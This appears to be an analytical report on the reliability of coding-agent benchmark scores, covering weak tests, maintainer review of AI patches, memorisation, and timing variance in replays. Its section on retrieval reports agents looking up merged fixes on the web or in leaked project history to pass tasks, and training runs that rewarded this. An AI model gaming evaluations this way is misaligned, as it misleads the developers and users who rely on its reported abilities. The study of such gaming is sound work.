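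*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes a more cautious way to strengthen tests, applied to SWE-Gym. Models from two developers judged passing patches without seeing the reference patch or the tests. A patch counted as a false acceptance only if running the code demonstrated a failure. The study found 484 such patches and left another 172 undetermined because both models judged them incorrect but no run had confirmed it. To protect correct patches, each new test had to accept the reference patch and every other passing patch that was not a known false acceptance. Under this rule, the final tests caught 264 of the 484 false acceptances and missed the other 220. In most of the tasks where the study could not add a test, every passing patch except the reference patch was wrong, so there was no independent correct solution to check a new test against.

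### What happens to the rankings?

False acceptances change an agent's rank only if some agents have more of them than their close rivals. In the study by Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 11 of 45 agents on Verified changed rank. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, leaving both at 53.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a separate 300-task subset, 18 of 44 agents changed rank.

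The number of changed ranks is a poor measure of the damage, because leading agents often have nearly equal scores. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the UTBoost tests to their 30 agents, scores fell by 0.7 points on average, yet 24 agents changed rank. With their own, stronger tests, all 30 did. Rank correlation, which equals 1 when the order stays the same, is a better measure. It was 0.98 with the UTBoost tests and 0.82 with the stronger ones. The order therefore stayed broadly similar, even though the top five, originally within 2.4 points of one another, changed places.

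### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A patch can work correctly and still be unfit for a project. Maintainers also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and does not make later changes harder. In March 2026, METR published a study that used maintainers' verdicts instead of automated ones.

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for 95 tasks, about a fifth of Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also included 47 reference patches without identifying them as such.

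METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub, the website where they normally work, and either accepted it or requested changes. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written it, although they may have guessed from the style or recognised an old patch. Each round contained at most one patch per task, and METR found no sign that seeing an issue again made the maintainers stricter or more lenient. The main departures from normal practice were that the project's automatic checks could not run and that METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a request that favoured the agents.

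For the main comparison, the maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted every patch that had failed as rejected. The maintainers accepted 68% of the reference patches, so METR adjusted for their strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches they accepted on 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. The automated scores needed no adjustment because every reference patch passes the hidden tests.

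After the adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the agents passed the hidden tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, so their gaps could reflect the project's standards, that reviewer's habits, or both.

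### Why did the maintainers reject patches?

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that did not fit the project. Only a patch that fails to solve the issue or breaks something is a false acceptance, since a badly written patch may still work. Because maintainers also judge code quality, the 24-point gap is compatible with the 6.4-point inflation that Wang and colleagues estimated.

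The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed review much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4 passed review little more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of its patches passed tests that the earlier model's had failed, but the maintainers rejected them for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

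Many rejected patches were nearly ready. METR also asked the maintainers to rate how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the original gap came from patches that needed only a little more work.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, the forerunner of this study, found an even sharper contrast on 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that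 passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

The earlier study's result of zero mergeable patches does not mean that agents improved from 0% to 33% in the following months. Its tasks were much larger, with reference patches that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March 2026 sample. Its reviewers also counted missing tests as a failure.

### Why did maintainers reject a third of the human patches?

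The projects had already merged all 47 reference patches, yet today's maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, the maintainers judged the reference patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher, so the rejections do not mean that a third of the patches are wrong. METR concludes that personal judgement affects the last step towards merging.

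Reviewers also disagree in other studies. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches. All five agreed on only 118, or 62%. Standards in METR's three projects may also have changed, since many of the issues are years old and a maintainer may now object to code that was normal then. METR's data cannot separate a change in standards from disagreement between reviewers.

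Dividing by 68% is a fair correction if maintainers would reject a good patch equally often whoever wrote it. That may not be true, because a maintainer who recognises an old patch may be more inclined to accept it, which would raise the baseline and lower the agents' adjusted scores. The human patches had also gone through review before the projects merged them, while the agents submitted their first attempt.

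The baseline is also uncertain because it depends on just 47 patches. A 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 with a baseline of 80%. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers' scores are lower than the automated ones throughout this range, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of the gap.

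Reference patches sometimes contain faults or changes unrelated to the issue. Wang and colleagues found two correct agent patches that differed from the reference patch only because the reference patch included unrelated changes. An older study of Java bugs, which *Patch correctness in automated program repair* also discusses, found 16 patches that people had labelled correct but behaved differently from the reference patch. On closer inspection, ten were wrong and six were correct. The false alarms came partly from invalid inputs and partly from imperfections or optimisations in the reference patches. A reference patch is good evidence of what the software should do, but a patch can differ from it and still be correct.

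### Did METR miss correct patches that failed the tests?

METR counted every failed patch as one that maintainers would reject, which assumes that false rejections are rare. It defended this assumption by citing the human screening of Verified and a small check in which maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests. They found a valid patch for only one of the 27 tasks covered (3.7%). By contrast, OpenAI's February audit found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 16% of Verified, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23%.

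These figures conflict less than they seem to. The patches METR checked came from a pilot and a later check, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for 1 in 27 would be about 0.1% to 19%, which includes OpenAI's minimum.

The studies also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR asked whether a particular failed patch should be merged. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong or badly written, in which case METR would not count a false rejection.

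As a rough estimate, if METR's 27 tasks were flawed as often as those in OpenAI's February sample (59%), about 16 of them would be flawed. Based on Aggarwal and Hu's experiment with loosened tests, 5 to 10 of the failed patches on those tasks (32% to 61%) would be functionally correct. METR's maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the hidden tests, so they might have accepted two to four of these. They accepted one, which could easily happen by chance. The expected number may also be lower, because weaker models fail many tasks that have sound tests.

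METR's check is therefore too small to rule out the problems that the other audits found. If false rejections are common, METR's main result overstates the gap. METR corrected for the 3.7% rate and found similar results, but if maintainers would accept one in ten of the patches that failed the tests, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 to about 18 points.

### How far do the results apply to newer agents?

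METR does not claim that its results reveal a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might resolve many of the problems with style and project conventions. The study covers one scaffold, one benchmark, and old issues from three projects. The latest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that newer models might do better.

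Automated scores have since risen well above the range these studies covered. According to Vals AI, which runs models on public benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% on Verified by September 2026, compared with 78.8% for the best agent in the SWE-ABS study. If 11% of Claude Opus 5's passing patches were wrong, it would have correctly solved about 86% of the tasks. However, the 11% rate comes from agents of early 2025, and a stronger model may make fewer such mistakes.

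Recent models score lower on Senior SWE-Bench, a newer benchmark on which Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each reached a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7% (Snorkel AI, 2026). The tasks differ from those in Verified, so the lower scores could reflect harder tasks as well as a different standard. To measure how much the gap has narrowed, maintainers would need to review the newer models' patches for the same 95 tasks.

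## How much of a score comes from answers the model has seen or looked up?

A correct patch is weak evidence of skill if the answer was in the agent's training data or the agent looked it up during the test.

When an agent looks up a solution, the log of its actions shows it opening the merged fix on the web or reading a later version of the project. Blocking the web and deleting the later history prevents most of this. Contamination doesn't appear in the log, because the model has the knowledge before the test begins. The only visible sign may be that an agent uses a name it could not have got from the task. Sealing the test environment doesn't prevent contamination, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge about their repaired version of Pro. Preventing it requires tasks whose solutions the model cannot have seen in training, though an agent can still look those solutions up if they are on the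 web by the time of the test.

### What can models recall?

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given each task's description, reference patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details, adjusting its approach between turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much information in its questions.

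All three models reproduced parts of reference patches or task descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of the Django username task and returned details of the issue, the corrected pattern with `\Z` and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title and produced the exact condition that a Django fix had added. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference patch.

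In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people question each model, revealing each issue piece by piece and comparing the model's answers with the hidden fix. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks in Verified and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The weakest kind of recall they recorded was naming an affected file or function, which a model that knows Django well might do without having seen the task.

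Reciting a solution proves that a model has seen it, but doesn't measure how many points that exposure adds to the model's score. The username fix changes two lines, and a programmer who knows how Python treats the dollar sign would probably write the same ones, so a model that can recite the fix might have solved the task without having seen it. Another model may do better on a task because it has seen the solution, even if it can't recite it. During the questioning, a questioner who knows the answer also spends 15 turns helping the model remember, and the benchmark provides no such help.

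GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in Verified that OpenAI judged almost impossible, which is better evidence that exposure leads to passes. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the hidden tests would check new behaviour. Overly strict tests like this one favour models that already know details missing from the issue.

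If such knowledge explained all 31 passes, it would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. The real contribution could be smaller, because an agent can sometimes guess a missing name from the surrounding code, or larger, because memory may also help on fair tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure during training. Its audit supports the claim that exposure affects scores, but does not show that the effect is growing, because it did not compare earlier models with later ones.

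### Can a model find the fault without seeing the code?

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but none of its files, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate on Verified, where it named a correct file for 76% of tasks. It did so for 69% of a sample from the rest of SWE-bench, 59% of more recent issues from the same projects, and 55% of issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. About a quarter of the Verified issues mention the file or import it in an example. Without such issues, o3's accuracy was 70% on Verified and 50% on the recent issues.

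An experienced Django developer could also name the right file quite often, so a high score alone is not suspicious. Comparing it with the score on recent issues is more useful because knowledge of a project should help with both. Liang and colleagues interpret the drop from 76% to 59% as a sign that models remember particular tasks. However, developers had screened the tasks in Verified for clear descriptions, which could explain some of the seven-point difference between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench. Some of the other ten points may come from newer issues about files that the projects added or moved after the model was trained.

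In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the reference patch had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer matched the reference version (tokens are words, symbols or parts of words). For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on recent issues from the same projects. For o3-mini, it was only 3.6% on Verified, so the overlap varies greatly between models.

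Liang and colleagues also gave models only the code that comes just before each fix and had them continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks in Verified, compared with 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The increase may reflect skill as well as memorisation, because many fixes are only a few lines long and a better model will more often write the expected line without having seen it. They ran this test only on Verified, so there is no result on unseen tasks to show how much of the increase came from skill.

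### What happens when the tasks are disguised?

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect in points. They changed how the tasks in Verified look to an agent but kept the same faults and graded the patches with the same hidden tests. One change reworded the issue. Another renamed the project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and used software to translate the agent's commands back into the real names. They also reordered functions within the relevant files and rewrote the code around the fault. After the last two changes, they ran the tests to confirm that the fault remained and nothing else had broken.

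The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved. Gemini ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | not reported | not reported | 42.3 |

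The full disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Rewording the issue had almost no effect, so the agents did not depend on recognising its wording. Most of the loss came from the new names. The agents also took more actions, and over 80% of the extra ones were for finding and reading code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions on the original project and 217 on the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times.

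These losses reflect familiarity with the codebase as well as memorised fixes. An agent familiar with Django has an advantage even on a Django bug it has never seen, and a developer who uses it on Django gets the same benefit, but the advantage disappears on a company's private code. The whole drop is therefore relevant to predicting how agents will perform on unfamiliar software, but it is probably too high as an estimate of how many solutions the models memorised.

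The disguise may also make the code harder for anyone to understand, because a name like `LedgerSuite` doesn't suggest database queries the way `QuerySet` does. To test for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that date from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, but needed 8% more actions with it.

This supports the view that the losses on Verified come from familiarity, but the test is small. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes when the tasks were disguised. A quarter of 19 is between four and five tasks, and ordinary variation between runs could hide a loss of that size. Chen and colleagues also ran this check on only one model.

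### Why not just use newer tasks?

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live regularly collect new issues from public projects. A model cannot have learned a fix in training if the fix was written afterwards, so a lower score on new tasks than on old ones can be a sign of contamination. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on the newer tasks, but that gap of almost 30 points can be attributed entirely to exposure only if the two sets of tasks are otherwise equally hard.

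That estimate is almost certainly too high, because the two sets differ in more than age. The tasks in Verified were screened and are mostly short. The newer ones may be harder, come from less familiar projects or have worse tests. The disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on Verified by only 11 points. If it removed most of the benefit of exposure, most of the 30-point gap comes from other differences between the tasks. This split is rough, because an agent might still recognise a disguised bug from its behaviour.

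Comparing each task with a disguised version of itself avoids this problem because the underlying repair stays the same. New tasks can then be used to check the disguise, as in the small experiment on SWE-rebench. Comparing raw scores on old and new tasks requires another way to match them for difficulty, such as human working times.

### How often do agents look up the answer?

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the 731 public tasks in Pro at its highest effort setting, and another AI agent read the logs. Without knowing which attempts had passed, that agent judged whether Claude had retrieved the known fix.

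It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had looked up the answer. In 57% of all attempts, Claude found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's later history, which the task's files included by mistake. In a task from another benchmark, an agent could not reproduce the reported bug because its copy of the program already contained the fix. It realised that somebody had solved the problem and searched for the fix.

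Cursor then reran the models with the project history removed and web access blocked, except to sites that supply software packages. Claude Opus 4.8's score on Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The table includes results from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model and effort setting | Open access | Closed access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
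| Pro | Claude Opus 4.8, max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Retrieval distorts comparisons because some models do it much more than others. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth of the 18 model settings that Cursor ran on Multilingual with open access, but last when access was closed. Closing access also removed most of the apparent gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, which shrank from 15 points to 6.

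Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model had the largest drop on Pro. A more serious limitation is that blocking the web also blocks ordinary documentation, and deleting the history removes old changes that a programmer might have good reason to consult. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from losing legitimate help, so Jain treats the difference as an approximation of the effect of leaked answers.

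### Did the agents need the answers they found?

An agent may look up a fix that it could have written itself. Successful retrieval accounted for about 55 points of Claude Opus 4.8's score on Pro (63% of 87.1), but closing access lowered the score by only 14 points. If the whole loss came from tasks whose fixes it had looked up, it could solve about three quarters of those tasks without help. Dan and colleagues found a similar proportion when they tested a frontier model that had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or 68%.

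The share of passes that an audit marks as retrieved is therefore a poor estimate of how inflated the score is, though it does show how much of the result lacks evidence of independent work. Claude Opus 4.8's score would fall from 87.1% to about 32% if a leaderboard gave no credit for retrieved fixes, but only to 73.0% if it blocked access instead. Both figures are valid, but they can't be meaningfully combined in one trend line.

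Other estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Dan and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repaired version of Pro. After the repairers blocked the leaks, one model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed. On 731 tasks, that would be a net loss of about 23 points.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the leaked project history alone and found that it raised scores on Pro by up to 6.9% for the affected models. When Cursor blocked access to both the history and the web, however, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The instructions given to the agents may explain some of the variation between studies. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping, and Gupta and colleagues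 prompted Claude models to aim for many actions, such as 50 or more.

Newer models do not always retrieve more answers. When Dan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 web access on their repaired tasks, it contacted sites that host code in 32 of 642 runs (5%) and downloaded the project in question in 25. That is far below the 57% that Cursor reported for web look-ups by Claude Opus 4.8, though the tasks, scaffold and instructions also differed. Because rates vary so much between models and set-ups, subtracting a standard number of points would not correct old leaderboard scores.

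### Can training teach a model to look up answers?

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a reward. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, a copied fix gets the same reward as an original one. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a training run in which a model's score on Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard. The developers became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they traced the gain to a loophole in the tasks' files.

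Models can still find answers after the project history is deleted. *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of training agents on mixed tasks, reports that models also recovered missing code from leftover build files and from second copies of the project's source, both in training and on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. The developers had to remove these copies as well as the history. SWE-bench has since removed later history from its own task files, but a laboratory that downloaded the files earlier may still be using the old version, as Cursor was.

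### Why did Artificial Analysis drop Pro?

VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, had also found agents on Pro copying the reference patch from the project history. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis replaced its selection of Pro tasks with DeepSWE in mid-June 2026 because of such copying.

The change altered the ranking. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 took first place with 77. Codex had scored only 31 on the Pro tasks, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

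This reshuffle does not measure the effect of cheating, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks. The index now weights its three benchmarks equally. If it also did so at the time, Codex's 11-point rise means that it scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on the Pro tasks. Blocking retrieval could lower its rivals' scores, but it could not raise Codex's by 33 points. Artificial Analysis called its selection from Pro "Hard", which suggests that it included many tasks that agents usually fail. Audits of Verified found that overly strict tests were concentrated among such tasks, so some of Codex's failures on Pro may have been correct solutions that the tests rejected.

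DeepSWE has 113 problems in five programming languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a newsletter article, states that Datacurve drew them from private code, which would greatly reduce the risk of contamination if correct. Artificial Analysis used DeepSWE in its index only briefly. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that it switched to FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, in October 2026 and to a newer version of FrontierCode in November. A forecaster who plotted the index through 2026 would therefore be combining scores from different benchmarks.

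### What can fresh, private or newly written tasks fix?

Developers now acknowledge memorisation in their own announcements. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes a note beside GPT-5.5's score on Pro, "labs have noted evidence of memorization." It also quotes a footnote from the release of Claude Opus 4.7, where Anthropic writes that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

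A memorisation screen flags tasks whose solutions a model appears to know already. A developer can then publish a second score that excludes those tasks, but the two scores are hard to compare. If the flagged tasks are mostly short and well known, the remaining tasks are harder, so the score would fall even if memorisation had made no difference. The screen will also miss exposure that helps a model without making it repeat recognisable text.

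A model can't have memorized the answers to new public tasks if it was trained before the fixes appeared. Later models may train on these tasks, so the maintainers must keep adding more, and each new batch may differ in difficulty from the last. In a trend line, error from changing difficulty can then replace error from memorization. Running an old model and a new one on the same new tasks still allows a fair comparison, provided that the fixes postdate the training of both. But the fixes are already public when the tasks are made, so an agent with open web access can still find the answers.

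The 132 tasks in the version of FrontierCode that Artificial Analysis now uses are unpublished, which prevents models from learning them as benchmark items. But the tasks involve changes to real open-source projects, whose code was already public. Agents have internet access, so software scans the log of each attempt for signs that the agent consulted the original fix, and a language model reviews the less certain cases. An attempt that relied on the fix scores zero. These checks can detect a look-up during the test, but not a fix that the model remembers from training, because remembering it leaves no trace in the log.

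Tasks that experts write from scratch, and whose solutions they keep private, address both problems, but outsiders have to trust the benchmark's owner. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it. Memorised answers may have contributed nothing to that 4.6-point gain, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the tests are any fairer than those in Verified and Pro.

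## Do results repeat on other machines and in other runs?

A score also depends on chance and on the computers that ran the test. An agent seldom writes the same patch twice, and the same patch can get a different result when regraded. A replay keeps the patch fixed, so it tests only the grading.

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a replay usually gives the same result. A test that checks whether Django rejects a username with a line break gives the same result on a slow processor as on a fast one. The result is more likely to change with the software installed around the project. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could wrongly fail, depending on the operating system or Python version. In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team therefore moved the grading into Docker containers, which package a program with the other software it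 needs. Epoch AI explains that each task has its own container because the container must preserve the exact state of the project just before the fix.

Running times vary between runs and between machines, even when programs run in containers. The processor may be doing other work, and the contents of its fast memory, the cache, differ from run to run. Programs on the same machine also compete for access to the main memory, and processors of different designs are faster at different kinds of work. These differences don't affect whether a function returns the right answer, but on a speed benchmark a small change in measured time can determine whether a patch passes.

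### Replaying 740 reference patches

In their audit of the three speed benchmarks, Chen and colleagues replayed all 740 official reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine. Two had Intel processors, which Google introduced in 2019 and 2024, and two had AMD processors from 2021 and 2025. All four had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, the same configuration reported for GSO and SWE-fficiency. They replayed each patch three times on each machine, for a total of 12 replays per patch.

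Each benchmark has its own rule for accepting a task, and Chen and colleagues applied that rule again to the replays:

- **GSO:** every selected performance test must still give correct results and run at least 1.2 times as fast as with the original code. For tasks with few tests, a speedup above 1.1 is enough.
- **SWE-Perf:** every selected test must pass with both versions of the code. The grader times each version 20 times, discards outliers and calculates how large a gain the timings support statistically. That gain must exceed 5%.
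- **SWE-fficiency:** the program must run correctly, and the average time saved must be more than twice the standard deviation of the patched program's times (a measure of how far they typically lie from their average).

Suppose a patch cuts a program's running time from 12 seconds to 10. It would just meet GSO's rule, but it would be disqualified if the patched program took 10.1 seconds in a replay. SWE-fficiency would accept it as long as the standard deviation stayed below one second. The patch saves 17% of the running time, so it would also easily pass SWE-Perf's rule if the timings were consistent.

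| Benchmark | Tasks | Ran in all 12 replays | Faster than the original code in all 12 | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 98 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 138 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Nearly all the losses come from timing, since only six tasks failed to run. In GSO, one patch gave different results from the original code, one task lacked outside data, one could not decode an image, and one relied on a processor instruction that did not work across the machines. The other two tasks, from SWE-Perf, had software missing from their containers.

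### Why do so few SWE-Perf patches hold up?

Chen and colleagues compared the size of each speed gain with its variation across the 12 replays. They expressed both as a change in running time, so a speedup of s becomes 1/s − 1. For example, GSO's minimum speedup of 1.2 is a change of −16.7%.

The median change in runtime for GSO is −54.20%, a speedup of 1/(1 − 0.542), or about 2.2. The median standard deviation across the replays is 3.81 percentage points. For a task with both median values, the change in runtime would have to shift by 37.5 points, nearly ten standard deviations, before the speedup dropped below 1.2, and by about 14 standard deviations before the patched program ran slower than the original.

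SWE-Perf's timings are steadier than GSO's, with a median standard deviation of 1.41 points. But its median change is −0.03%, so the standard deviation is more than 40 times the gain, and a task with these values would come out slower almost as often as faster. SWE-fficiency resembles GSO, with a median change of −56.04% and a standard deviation of 2.41 points.

SWE-Perf's figure is not quite comparable with the other two because it is the gain that the timings support statistically, which is a stricter measure than the difference between average times. The stricter measure cannot explain why most of the gains that had qualified these tasks did not reappear, because SWE-Perf's rule for including tasks uses the same measure and requires more than 5%.

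Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of tests is one reason. SWE-Perf reuses each project's own tests, and developers write most of those to check correctness, not speed. If the improved function accounts for 2% of a test's running time, doubling its speed shortens the test by only 1%. Luck in the original selection may also have contributed. When a benchmark's creators time many candidates and keep those above a threshold, some will have crossed it by chance, and their results tend to be lower when somebody times them again.

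### How much depends on requiring all 12 replays?

A single failure in 12 replays was enough to exclude a task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may undercount usable tasks. A patch that meets its benchmark's rule 95% of the time would meet it in all 12 independent replays only 54% of the time.

The published counts give only a range for how often the patches failed. In GSO, 59 of the 98 tasks that ran broke the rule at least once. The share of all replays that met the rule is therefore between 40%, if those tasks failed every time, and 95%, if each failed only once. A single GSO run may therefore have more than 39 usable tasks. For SWE-fficiency, the range is 83% to 99%.

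The strict requirement matters much less for SWE-Perf. In 101 of its 138 runnable tasks, the median change was within five points of zero, so those patches must have missed the 5% threshold in at least six of their 12 replays. Even if a task had to pass in only most of its replays, no more than 37 tasks could qualify.

GSO's low count is harder to explain, given the large gains. It is probably partly because GSO's rule applies to each test separately, while the median of −54.20% describes whole tasks. If a task had ten tests, its patch would have to reach the required speedup in 120 separate comparisons. With a 99% chance of success in each, it would pass all of them only 30% of the time. Many of the excluded GSO tasks may therefore have a large and real overall gain but one test close to the threshold.

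Whether 12 out of 12 is a fair standard depends on the purpose. A benchmark that accepts results from any machine needs tasks that work on all of them, but a laboratory comparing two agents on one machine needs only tasks that work there, and could check them by replaying the reference patches first. The four machines came from one cloud provider and had the same number of virtual processors and the same amount of memory, so replays on smaller or busier machines might have excluded more tasks. When Chen and colleagues later counted the tasks agents had already matched, they used only the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had passed every replay.

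### Which tasks do testers leave out?

Containers have not removed every fault from pass-or-fail benchmarks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in Verified because they do not run reliably on its computers. Some have tests that cannot pass without internet access, which Epoch AI blocks to stop models from looking up the answers. Others use a version of the project that is incompatible with the software listed for it.

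Developers have also left out tasks, and not always the same number, so scores reported for the same benchmark can cover different tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic used all 500 for later releases. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that OpenAI also used 477 for o3 and o4-mini.

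The effect depends on how a model would have done on the missing tasks. With 16 tasks missing, the difference between the two scores is

difference = (16/500) × (score on the 484 tasks − score on the 16 tasks)

Leaving out the 16 tasks can change a model's score by at most 3.2 points. A model that solved all of the other 484 and none of the 16 would score 100% on the smaller set and 96.8% on the full one. Epoch AI expects the actual difference to be far smaller, because at least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16. Its example is GPT-5 Mini, which scored 59.9% on the full set in the SWE-bench team's runs and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks.

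OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the 477 Verified tasks that ran, or 52.1% of the full 500 if the other 23 count as failures. If it had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7%. OpenAI also listed the missing tasks by name, so anyone with task-by-task results for another model can compare the two models on the same 477. The missing tasks are not a random sample of the benchmark, since seven come from Matplotlib and only two from Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified.

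An uncertainty of a few points in the score of a model at 55% makes little difference to a trend that has risen by more than 60 points. It matters more near the top. In September 2026, the seven best models on the Vals AI leaderboard, which uses all 500 tasks, were within two points of each other. Leaving out 16 tasks could in principle change a score by more than two points.

### Do memory and time limits change the score?

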